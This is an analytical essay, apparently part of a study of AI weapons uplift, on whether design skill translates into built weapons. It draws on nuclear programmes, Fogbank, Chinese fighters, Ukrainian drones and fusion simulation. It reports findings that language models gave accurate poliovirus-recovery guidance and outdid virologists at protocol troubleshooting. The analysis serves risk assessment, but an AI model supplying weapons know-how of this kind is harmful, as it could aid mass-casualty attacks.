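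The time these states took to build a bomb is poor evidence on its own. They all also had to produce nuclear material, which was an enormous industrial task, and Britain had less money and fewer people to spare than the wartime United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to conclude that a bomb takes any particular number of years. The kind of work the teams had to repeat is stronger evidence. The Soviet and British teams had the design but still struggled for years with castings, circuits and assembly.

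The record of first nuclear tests counts against the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded, although France and China had no close contact with an earlier successful design team. That shouldn't have happened if the skill passed only from person to person. The second step must therefore include re-creation by trial and error, which means that lack of contact delays a determined state but doesn't stop it. Carrigan adds that successful nuclear states have almost never recruited foreign weapons experts. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian programmes, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The skills a weapons programme needs may thus come from a neighbouring,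 legal field.

Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two test devices fizzled in 1953. The first left its supporting tower standing. Dennis treats the episode as a sign that good people with full documentation can lack the necessary skill. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had built, so its failures are better evidence about the difficulty of building a new design than of copying an existing one. That makes them more relevant to the present question, because a competent, well-funded team with every document about the existing weapon still misjudged a new one.

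By 1991 Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought advanced equipment from many Western companies. It had produced at least five designs, each better than the last according to an American weapons designer, but no final, practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a judgement that its main weakness was a lack of skilled personnel. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its likely source of plutonium, so the lack of skill was one cause of delay among several. Iraq had literature, software and improving designs, which are much of what an AI that scores highly on computational research would give a state today, but it still had no device.

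Even if building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, they may not be easy to uninvent. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for caution: later builders would know that such weapons are possible, they could draw on skills from the civilian nuclear industry, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the sophisticated ones in today's arsenals. Losing particular skills is easier to imagine. The United States, for example, had to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, recasts uninvention as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part.

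### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s the American government tested how much a newcomer could do with written knowledge. By the spring of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth. Officials wondered which country might be the last, the "nth". According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the Livermore laboratory set up the secret Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons and no access to secrets could produce a credible design.

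Livermore picked three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons design. They started in the university library. Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to spread civilian nuclear technology, had made a great deal of useful material public. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they wrote a description of it, and an intermediary passed this to anonymous weapons designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The work also involved a few controlled explosions and many hours of computer modelling with punched cards.

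They handed in their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. They were then sent to government agencies and research institutions to lecture on it, without being told whether it was any good. After the last talk, a Livermore designer told them that the device, which nobody built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

This gives considerable support to people who doubt the importance of tacit knowledge. Three people working part-time with a library did what governments had assumed would take a secret laboratory. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium or uranium, not know-how. Dave Dobson, one of the three, said that their great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. Everyone who copies an existing weapon has the same advantage.

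MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is consistent with the Livermore experiment, because they never claimed that designing a weapon takes secret skill. They mention reports that American undergraduates had drafted roughly feasible designs from public documents. On the five-level scale, the Livermore trio reached "designed", while the Soviet and British teams had struggled with "made" and "worked once". The trio also had help that a small country would lack. When they asked what an experiment would show, professionals answered, drawing on calculations and judgement shaped by real nuclear tests. One of these professionals also judged the design, so the verdict can't show that such judgement is unnecessary.

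The experiment is probably the closest precedent for a modern test of computational research competence. The physicists read the open literature, ran models and proposed a design, which experts gave a passing grade. The government learned that a small team could design a bomb, but not how much longer that team would need to make one. Because the task was to rediscover a known weapon, the graders also knew what a good answer looked like, but they would not know this for a novel weapon.

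### Small teams and centrifuges

The spread of centrifuges is a harder case for those who stress tacit knowledge, because many of the countries that tried to build them succeeded. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly all states now have the technical ability to build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". MIT News reports that he also concluded that existing controls on technology would not have stopped past programmes.

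The American wartime enrichment plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak. According to a passage from Kemp reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could do the job with centrifuges. Kemp attributes this to the technology staying the same while the general industrial skill of states kept growing. Many countries now have people who can do work that once required rare specialists.

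This is a serious objection to the view that a lack of tacit knowledge prevents success, but it is much less damaging to the view that this lack only causes delay. Dennis, who draws heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi, calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a "show stopper". A few dozen technicians also have tacit knowledge from ordinary machine shops. And a centrifuge produces only the material for a weapon.

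The two sides disagree at root about how hard it is to re-create missing skill, which differs between technologies. A team can replace a failed centrifuge, and can run many of them and compare. Iran lost some machines and some weeks because its technicians worked with bare hands. A nuclear explosion destroys the instruments nearest to it, and even a successful one leaves designers unsure why it went as it did. A small team can probably make up for a lack of experience when failures are cheap, quick and easy to interpret, but experience is worth more when they are expensive or ambiguous, because it reduces the number of failures.

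A novel weapon could fall at either end of this range. In one respect it is harder than anything in Kemp's history, because no one has built one and the relevant tacit knowledge does not exist in anyone's head or in any manual. Its builders could borrow general craft from neighbouring fields, but they would have to discover the rest by trial and error, without knowing whether success was possible.

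### Whether AI can supply what people never wrote down

AI might make known weapons easier to build by putting more tacit knowledge into words, or by finding where somebody already has. Early assessments mostly set this possibility aside. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. It also stressed that information is only part of what an attack requires, because no harm can occur until somebody has physically produced and released a biological agent.

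Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that such safety assessments have treated tacit knowledge as a barrier without good reason. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 through complicated chemical work without formal expertise, and past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. They use these cases to identify "elements of success", the things a person must get right in a technical project, and argue that a model can describe them in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Their working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), adds that existing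 benchmarks overlook the help that AI gives to people who are already skilled.

The criticism of the assumption is fair. "It takes tacit knowledge" can become an excuse not to investigate, and if most of the missing knowledge is relational, a good explainer could supply much of it. But the Norwegian case is a single example, picked because it succeeded. It shows that an untrained person can do such work, though we don't know how many others tried and failed. It also happened more than ten years before chatbots became common. If he could do it with the sources available in 2011, the case is evidence that determination and written instructions are sometimes enough, which makes it harder to say what AI would have added.

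Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the guidance in their dialogues with the models was correct. They didn't have inexperienced people follow it, so they rely on their argument that words can convey what matters to infer that accurate guidance would lead to success. Newer models probably explain better than those of 2024, but better explanations don't show that inexperienced people would succeed by following them.

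Scholars of earlier biological programmes would expect a wide gap between skill at computational research and the ability to build a weapon. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the laboratory that first synthesised poliovirus, emphasised how much its success depended on hands-on skill that the published paper left out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that the fate of past state programmes depended heavily on how they organised people and kept their skills together. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson accepted in 2014 that information technology had eroded some tacit knowledge, but warned that leaving it out of the analysis distorts the threat. All of them wrote before today's language models existed, so their evidence can't show how much a model that patiently answers every question would have helped, though it does give reason to doubt that the answers alone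 would have been enough.

The two camps may be talking about different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a task has 25 unwritten details that a person could look up if somebody had recorded them, and five steps that take a practised hand. These figures are invented. A newcomer gets each detail right with a chance of 0.95 and each manual step with a chance of 0.5, so the chance that the first attempt succeeds is

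0.95²⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

If an AI system raises the chance for each detail to 0.99, the total becomes

0.99²⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 2.4 per cent

The AI nearly triples the newcomer's chance of success, but the newcomer still fails more than 97 times in a hundred. If the five manual steps were easy, with a 0.95 chance of success each, the same help would raise the overall chance from about 21 to about 60 per cent. Brent and McKelvey could therefore be right about tasks with easy manual steps, and Vogel about tasks with hard ones. The difficulty of those steps depends on the task, so scoring the model's answers cannot show which type a task is. The newcomer may also get better with practice, which favours anyone able to keep trying.

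### Answering a question and having the skill

The most quoted evidence that AI already has tacit knowledge is a test of troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that in one study, language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94 per cent of the experts tested, drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare. This counts strongly against the idea that models know only what is in textbooks. They have evidently acquired some of the relational kind of tacit knowledge.

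However, the comparison covers only one part of an expert's work. Before anyone can troubleshoot, somebody has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which circumstances are worth mentioning. Whoever writes a question has already done both. For example, a question about the Iranian centrifuges might read, "Our machines keep going out of balance. Technicians assemble them by hand, without gloves. What is the likely cause?" This question is easy because it mentions the cause, the lack of gloves. The engineers had found the problem difficult because it had not occurred to them that gloves were relevant.

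A model could still have helped them. Given only a report that the machines were going out of balance, it might have listed contamination among twenty possible causes, and checking twenty causes is faster than searching without a list. An AI system with a camera might have spotted the bare hands itself. The gap between answering questions and doing the work can therefore change, and it will probably narrow first for faults that can be seen or described.

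The gap should narrow more slowly for manual skills. A virologist who scores worse than the model on the written test can still handle cells, while a novice may not be able to carry out the model's excellent answer. The 94 per cent figure compares a model with experts on a written test. It does not measure how a novice using the model would compare with those experts at a bench.

Machines may take over some of the manual work, as they did with PCR. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes partly automated laboratories that can shorten some experiments from months to hours, and warns that skills which once held back weapons development may spread as a result. It also notes that people remain essential to oversee and carry out the work. Automation helps most with procedures that many laboratories already perform, because somebody has to know a procedure well before anyone can build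 a machine to do it. PCR took unusual manual skill before it became a product. A team developing an unprecedented weapon would be at that earlier stage, when nobody has yet worked out the useful details that a model could learn.

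## Why a design does not settle whether a device can be made

Even if an AI system could supply all the know-how that people never wrote down, the team using it would still need metal of the right grade, machines that cut accurately enough, and somebody willing to sell them both. Dennis opens his study of nuclear weapons with what he calls an incomplete list of what a country needs to build one. It includes physicists, chemists and computing power, but also nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test. A language model might replace some of these people, but it could not replace the plants or the test site.

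### What fabrication involves

Materials can be scarce because they are hard to produce or because governments control their sale. Scarcity limits testing as well as building, since a team with material for only one device can't learn from a failed one. The United States used its wartime uranium bomb without a full test because, as Dennis explains, it could not have produced enough uranium for another before January 1946. A new material may also differ from what designers assumed. The plutonium from the wartime plants would not work in the type of bomb physicists had planned for it, so Los Alamos had to develop another.

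Shaping the parts takes machine tools such as lathes and grinders. How good these have to be depends on the tolerance, which is how far a part may depart from its drawing. Nearly any workshop can make the 20-millimetre-thick shaft of the engineer's pump if the thickness may be off by a tenth of a millimetre. If it may be off by only a thousandth, the workshop needs a much better machine, an instrument that can measure such a small difference, and a steady temperature, because a steel shaft of that size grows by a thousandth of a millimetre when it warms by four or five degrees. Small errors also add up. Ten parts in a row, each a tenth of a millimetre too long, make an assembly one millimetre too long.

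Process control means keeping manufacturing conditions, such as heat, timing and cleanliness, the same from batch to batch. The properties of many materials depend on these conditions as well as on the ingredients. A factory's staff can control only the conditions that somebody has noticed, and they may not know which of them matter.

In manufacturing, yield is the share of output that is good enough to use. If a product goes through 50 steps and each goes right 99 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the products are usable. With 500 steps at the same rate, fewer than 1 per cent are. To get back to 60 per cent, the factory has to cut the failure rate at each step tenfold, to 0.1 per cent. Real factories get higher yields than this calculation gives because they inspect and repair along the way, but that takes time and money, and it only works for faults that an inspector can see.

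Hardly any manufacturer makes every part itself. A supplier can change its own process without telling anyone, or stop selling because a government forbids it. Even when every part has arrived and meets its specification, the manufacturer still has to get them to work together, which engineers call systems integration. A pump's motor may pass every test on its own and then heat the seal beside it until the seal leaks.

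### A material that its own makers struggled to reproduce

Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make, is a case of poor process control in a country with nearly every other advantage. From 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. American plants had made it in the 1980s, but according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had left, and the only production facility left was a small pilot plant.

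NNSA saw the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes. It also dropped the substitute at first because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before.

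In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems and delay cost $69 million. More than a third of that went to keeping an assembly plant ready while it had no warheads to assemble.

The fault arose because the new process made a purer material than the old one, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal. Fogbank needed an impurity that the old process had happened to leave in. The original workers had never recorded or controlled it because they didn't know that it mattered. Once the engineers traced the fault, they changed the process to put the impurity back.

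NNSA denies that it ever lost the knowledge. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that it still had the recipe and met only the usual difficulties of starting to produce a complex material, though the loss of experienced staff made them worse. The Center blamed poor planning and incompetent management at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The delays support this view, since the plant opened a year late and the programme ran a year late. But although bad management explains why the agency had too little time, it doesn't explain why the work needed so much. The Los Alamos account suggests that even if the whole recipe had survived, it might not have been enough, because it had never included the crucial fact.

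An AI system that had read every surviving record would not have found the impurity's role in them either. As with the Iranian centrifuges, though, it might have listed purity among the things to check. Thousands of existing warheads contained working Fogbank, so the engineers could then have compared the new material with the old. The builders of a novel weapon would have no working sample to compare theirs with.

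Better computing did help NNSA pursue a substitute for Fogbank. In 2000, according to GAO, the simulations at Los Alamos were not good enough to prove that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for the agency to start developing a substitute, at a cost of $23 million. Computational skill can therefore sometimes help find a design that avoids a fabrication problem.

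For the B61 bomb, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose to develop a substitute for a critical material, then found that it could not produce the substitute. It stayed on schedule only by relaxing some of its objectives, reusing the original material and refurbishing less than a third of the planned bombs, at nearly twice the planned cost per bomb.

### Why stolen designs did not close the gap

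Unlike Fogbank, which is a single material, a modern fighter aircraft has many parts that must all be right at once. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that a state gains a lot by copying such an aircraft, because it avoids the original developer's research costs. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become less and less true.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difficulty of copying weapons to their complexity, which has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century. More components can interfere with one another in more ways, and designers have to foresee or discover each problem and then solve it. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, held in the habits and experience of large organisations, so the drawings don't contain it. A copier therefore has to build up much of the leader's industrial base before the drawings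 are useful. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli add that extremely minor flaws can make a whole system fail, or leave an aircraft open to enemy countermeasures, so modern weapons need years of testing and refinement.

*Why China has not Caught up yet* uses the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915 as its historical case. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made earlier ones obsolete. Within three years Germany commissioned a comparable ship, which was a serious rival even though it used an older type of engine than Dreadnought's turbines.

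The modern case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2018 that China was still struggling, despite advantages that should have made copying easy. They describe these advantages in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*: money, a huge manufacturing sector, access to foreign firms and, by many accounts, a great deal of stolen data. Their two-part essay in The Diplomat, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), traces the trouble to jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. Problems had plagued even the J-15, a Chinese fighter of the previous generation.

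They remark that a 0.1 per cent probability of engine failure is unacceptable for a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance of failure on each flight, a hundred such fighters each flying 200 times a year would average 20 engine failures a year.

The article drew replies in the same journal, including letters by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues published as *Correspondence* (2019). In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), published in The Diplomat, Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, raised a different explanation, that export controls and intellectual property law keep countries such as China away from parts of the industrial base they would need. He also thought that Gilli and Gilli said too little about the arms trade, through which states often hand over technology willingly. If legal barriers held China back, and not complexity alone, a country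 with willing suppliers could catch up faster than the article implies.

Farley also questioned the comparison between a battleship and a stealth fighter, which Gilli and Gilli defended in The Diplomat. One weakness of the comparison is that Germany in 1906 was already Britain's industrial equal in many fields, while China started much further behind the United States. Because the two cases differ in both the complexity of the weapon and the strength of the copier, the comparison can't separate their effects.

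The gap has also narrowed since. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, and cites a 2021 Pentagon assessment that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. It still lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as a limit of this approach. China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers, and newer J-20s use Chinese engines instead of the Russian ones in the first. Two more advanced combat aircraft appeared in test flights in December 2024. Outsiders can't measure how these aircraft compare with American ones, but "still struggling" no longer describes Chinese aviation fairly. The difficulty of copying now looks more like a delay of a decade or two than a permanent barrier, much as a lack of tacit knowledge slowed nuclear programmes without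 stopping them.

China needed many years to copy aircraft that were known to fly, so a state should not expect a language model's design for an untried weapon to save it more time than a proven design saved China. But someone inventing a weapon can choose a design that their workshop can make. China could not lower its standard in this way, because it was trying to match a particular American aircraft.

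### Drones from commercial parts

The war in Ukraine has provided many examples of weapons designed around what their makers could manufacture. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. It costs $30,000 to $35,000, and open-source trackers had counted roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Russia built it under sanctions, with limited access to advanced manufacturing, and used smuggled Western components, including small commercial computers made by Nvidia. The manufacturer could respond within weeks when operators reported a weakness, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment.

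Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of Lancet drones hit their targets. If so, each hit cost about $39,000 to $45,000 in drones. At half that hit rate, each would cost $77,000 to $90,000, still little compared with the artillery and air-defence equipment under attack, which was often worth millions. An army can make up for a cheap drone's unreliability by sending another, but it could not use a jet engine that failed half the time.

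Ruzic wants the Pentagon to buy weapons differently, so he has a reason to stress what cheap weapons achieve. But he also reports that they were less reliable, that their failure rates are secret, and that losing Western components disrupted production and lowered quality. The Lancet's maker was an established company in a country with a large arms industry, so the weapon's success is better evidence of what a capable actor can do without the best tools than of what a small group could do.

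Ukraine's drone industry is closer to a test of what small producers can make. Ruzic describes small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers working as one system, with charities raising money for specific needs within days and a government programme moving commercial technology into combat within weeks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that the country could produce four million drones a year. This was a claim about capacity, not deliveries, but it indicates a scale that no producer of fighter aircraft could approach. A British minister cited by Ruzic said Britain increased its drone deliveries to Ukraine from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025.

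Several changes in civilian industry make this possible. Motors, cameras, batteries and radio parts are on sale because hobbyists, farmers and phone makers buy them in enormous numbers. A contract manufacturer, a factory that makes other companies' products to order, can turn a circuit drawing into finished boards, so the customer needs no machinery. A 3D printer can produce a bracket or a casing from a file, and a changed version the next day. In each case someone else has already solved the hard problems of tolerance and process control. A drone's computer chip is made to far finer tolerances than anything in a 1906 battleship, but the person assembling the drone only has to connect it properly.

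This help is limited to what the civilian market supplies. A printer can make the bracket that holds a chip but not the chip itself, and no civilian supplier sells a part that only weapons use. Components can also become unavailable when a government tightens its controls, as Russia found. Ukraine's system also depends on the war. Ruzic thinks other countries could adopt some of its methods, such as placing engineers with military units, but could not reproduce the public support and tolerance of personal risk that come from fighting for survival. A group working in secret would lack both the open suppliers and the thousands of users who report faults.

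### Complexity, tolerance and novelty

How hard a device is to make depends mainly on its complexity and tolerances, and much less on whether anyone has made one before. Fogbank and stealth fighters were existing technologies, yet experienced manufacturers failed for years to make them. The first people to arm a hobby drone had a novel weapon in the sense used here, but they could buy nearly every part and assemble the weapon on a table. A novel weapon could be as intricate as a stealth aircraft, or it could be a new arrangement of ordinary things. For the latter kind, the fabrication figures in the chain of four steps would be much higher.

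The same score for design skill should therefore predict success better for some devices than for others. If a design uses bought parts with generous tolerances, and its builders can keep going after losing many copies, they will probably get it working or quickly learn why it doesn't work. If it needs a new material, very fine tolerances or thousands of components that must not fail, even an excellent design is weak evidence that they will succeed. A shortage of a single controlled material can also make a simple device hard to build, as the shortage of uranium did for the simpler of the two wartime bombs.

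Novelty still adds a difficulty, because the makers of a new device have to find out which tolerances matter. Until they do, they can't tell whether the device will be easy to make, like the drones, or hard, like the fighters. Its drawing may permit a variation of a tenth of a millimetre when the device will only work within a hundredth. Makers of a known device usually know which tolerances matter, though Fogbank is an exception.

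Designers can also affect whether a device can be made, as the Lancet's makers did when they gave up some sophistication to produce it in quantity. A test that scores only simulated performance would not detect a model's skill at such choices, and might rank a design that nobody could build above one that could be built.

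## When simulation can stand in for physical tests

The makers of a new device can find out which tolerances matter by building copies until some fail, and they might also be able to find out by simulation. If a simulation showed what happens when a part is a hundredth of a millimetre too thick, they could skip much of the trial and error that took earlier weapons programmes years. An AI system that ran simulations well would then bring them much closer to a working device. How much closer depends on how often simulated results match physical tests.

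### What a test adds to a calculation

A pump that runs smoothly in simulation may leak when a workshop builds it, perhaps because the simulation left something out. For example, the program may treat the casing as perfectly rigid, while the real casing bends slightly under pressure and opens a gap beside the seal. Engineers call this an unmodelled effect. It may be missing because nobody knew about it, or because including it would have made the program too slow.

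The pump she builds may also differ from the one she simulated. If its shaft is slightly too thick and its seal slightly too hard, a design that works with average parts could fail. She can simulate a thousand pumps with slightly different parts, but she has to specify how much the parts vary, and she can learn that only by measuring real ones.

The pump may also fail in a way that nobody had listed. For example, the customer's cleaning fluid might soften the seal. A simulation would show this only if someone had thought to include the fluid, but a pump on trial in the customer's factory would leak regardless.

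Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) concedes in its own magazine that even the most complex models "never simulate reality perfectly". It adds that experiments have limits too. Those at its fusion laser can produce too much data for people to interpret, or plenty of one kind and too little of another. A test often shows that something went wrong but not why, so scientists want simulations even when they can test.

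### Conditions for relying on a simulation

A simulation can replace a test without being perfect, as long as it is right about what the designer needs to know. This is most likely under four conditions:

1. Scientists know the equations that govern the device. They know them for radio waves and for the bending of steel. For the ageing of a rubber seal, engineers mostly use formulas fitted to past measurements.
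2. A computer can solve the equations in enough detail. Halving the spacing of the grid in a three-dimensional simulation of a flow gives eight times as many points and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. A grid ten times finer takes about 10,000 times the work.
3. Somebody has calibrated the program, which means comparing its results with measurements on similar devices and correcting it.
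4. The new device stays within the range of those measurements.

The last condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the engineer measures how much her pump leaks at speeds of up to 3,000 turns a minute. With x as the speed in thousands of turns, two formulas fit her data:

leak = x and leak = x + 0.005x³

At 3,000 turns they give 3 and 3.135, a difference of less than 5 per cent, which her instruments may not detect. At 20,000 turns they give 20 and 60. She can't tell from her measurements which to believe, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

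An antenna built for NASA met these conditions unusually well. In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three small satellites to test new equipment, including an antenna designed by an evolutionary program. The program generated many random designs for a bent wire and simulated how well each would send and receive signals. It kept the best designs, altered and combined them, and repeated this over many generations. Engineers built and measured prototypes before the flight, and the antenna worked in space.

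An engineer probably wouldn't have drawn that shape, so novelty alone doesn't make a simulation unreliable. Maxwell's equations, which date from the nineteenth century, describe an antenna almost completely. A computer can solve them for a short piece of wire, and engineers had checked such programs against many real antennas. If a weapon were new only as an odd arrangement of things that scientists can calculate accurately, it might also work much as simulated.

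Calibration is easiest when the new device is nearly a copy of an old one. NASA used data from the 2022 launch of its Artemis I rocket to simulate conditions around the launchpad, where a system pumps in water to dampen the noise. The simulations showed that the exhaust could push the water aside and greatly raise the pressure on parts of the pad. Engineers adapted the platform before Artemis II, which used the same type of rocket. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has similarly flown instruments on a small research rocket to measure vibration. A Sandia engineer says in *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* that these measurements help his team understand its models and predict conditions on new vehicles.

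The more novel a device is, the fewer measurements exist on similar devices, and the more likely it is to operate outside their range. If only the combination of parts is new, designers may simulate each part well but still mispredict how the parts affect each other. If the working principle is new, they may have no measurements to calibrate the simulation against. An AI system's score on simulated design tasks is therefore likely to be least informative about weapons that assessors have no specific test for, except where the physics is as well understood as an antenna's.

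### The laser that was ten years late

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore had excellent physicists, some of the world's largest computers and decades of earlier work on lasers. Its 192 laser beams heat a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, producing X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. The aim was ignition, defined here as getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivers. Experiments began in 2010. The laboratory's plans relied heavily on simulations and called for ignition by the autumn of 2012, but the facility didn't achieve it until December 2022.

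A 2016 analysis of one failed shot from March 2012, by Daniel Clark and colleagues at Livermore, indicates what the early simulations lacked. Clark's team simulated the shot several times, adding different imperfections, and compared the number of neutrons, which measures how much fusion took place. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the page from the analysis.

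| What the simulation included | Neutrons, compared with the real shot |
|---|---|
| A perfectly symmetrical implosion | 79 times as many |
| Uneven X-rays only | 9 times |
| The membrane that holds the capsule only | 5 times |
| All known flaws, in two dimensions | 2.6 times |
| All known flaws, in three dimensions | 1.4 times |

The largest single cause was the membrane, an extremely thin film that held the capsule in place. Multiplying the separate effects of the flaws would have overstated their combined effect. Individually, the membrane cut the yield by a factor of 15, the uneven X-rays by a factor of 8 and the capsule's rough surface by a factor of 5. Together these make a factor of 600, but the two-dimensional simulation with all the flaws gave a factor of only 30. After the team changed the design, the uneven X-rays did the most damage in a shot from September 2013, and the membrane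 came second.

Once the simulation included the right flaws in enough detail, it came within 40 or 50 per cent of the measured result, so the equations were largely sound. But Clark's team did this four years after the shot, when they already knew the result. Before the shot, nobody could have been sure which of the many small imperfections to simulate in detail.

Livermore's scientists spent the following years changing the shape of the laser pulse and the capsule's material and size. In August 2021 a shot produced a record 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. When they repeated the same design several times, the results varied widely because each capsule is different and the laser fires slightly differently each time.

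These repeats allowed a different kind of forecast. For each shot, a team led by Brian Spears worked out which hidden flaws would best explain the measurements. That required about a million evaluations, far too many for the full simulation, so the team trained a neural network on some 30,000 simulations to imitate it quickly. The team then combined the flaws inferred from all the shots into what team member Kelli Humbird described to Gizmodo as "a distribution of things that go wrong". With that distribution, the team could apply the same flaws to a new design and calculate how often it would ignite.

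Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team forecast a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition for the shot of 5 December 2022, compared with 17.3 per cent for the design of August 2021. The team showed this forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, in which the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15.

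Later accounts give a higher probability. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Science, puts it above 70 per cent in its abstract and dates the prediction to before the experiment. Gizmodo gives the paper's exact figure as 74 per cent, but also reports that changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70. An abstract for a talk at Imperial College London, like the laboratory's account, puts the forecast a week before the shot at around 50 per cent. The 74 per cent figure most likely comes from an improved version of the model. If so, it measures how well the model fits a known result, and the actual forecast was 50 per cent.

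A single success can't show which figure was better, because a success is only about one and a half times as likely if the chance is 74 per cent as it is if the chance is 50 per cent. Humbird herself cautioned that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. Later shots with the same design are better evidence, and Kustowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the results of those shots also fitted the predictions.

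The forecast was a real achievement, but the new design was close to one already tested. It used 8 per cent more laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule at the same facility, and the team had already measured the flaws on nearly the same target. The forecast also relied on a record that took 12 years of experiments to collect. Like Livermore in 2010, the inventors of a novel weapon would have good equations but no such record of what goes wrong.

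### Warheads that nobody explodes

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Since then its laboratories have used a programme called stockpile stewardship, which combines inspections, simulations and smaller experiments, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. This is probably the most consequential case of simulation replacing a physical test, but it doesn't show that good enough simulation makes all testing unnecessary, because the programme also relies on inspections and smaller experiments.

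But physicists spent decades comparing the programs' calculations with the results of more than a thousand American nuclear tests and adjusting them. The warheads they now assess also have designs that were tested, so the programs mostly have to calculate how age or a replaced part changes something that once worked. Iraq had no tests of its own to check its programs against.

Hugh Gusterson, an American anthropologist who did long fieldwork at Livermore, has doubted whether simulation can do for weapons designers what testing did. A test could prove a confident designer wrong in front of colleagues. Designers developed their judgement this way, and the laboratories learned whose judgement to trust. Designers who joined after 1992 have never had that experience, and they may come to trust their simulations too much because there are no tests to contradict them.

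The laboratories reply that plenty of evidence still exposes their errors. Their staff check the programs against old test data and new experiments, including those at the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser whose results certainly showed that its designers had made mistakes. The laboratories' directors also report every year on whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing, and for decades they have found no technical reason to do so. The directors are not neutral, since stewardship funds much of their laboratories' work. Still, they would take a great personal risk by vouching for a weapon they believed might fail.

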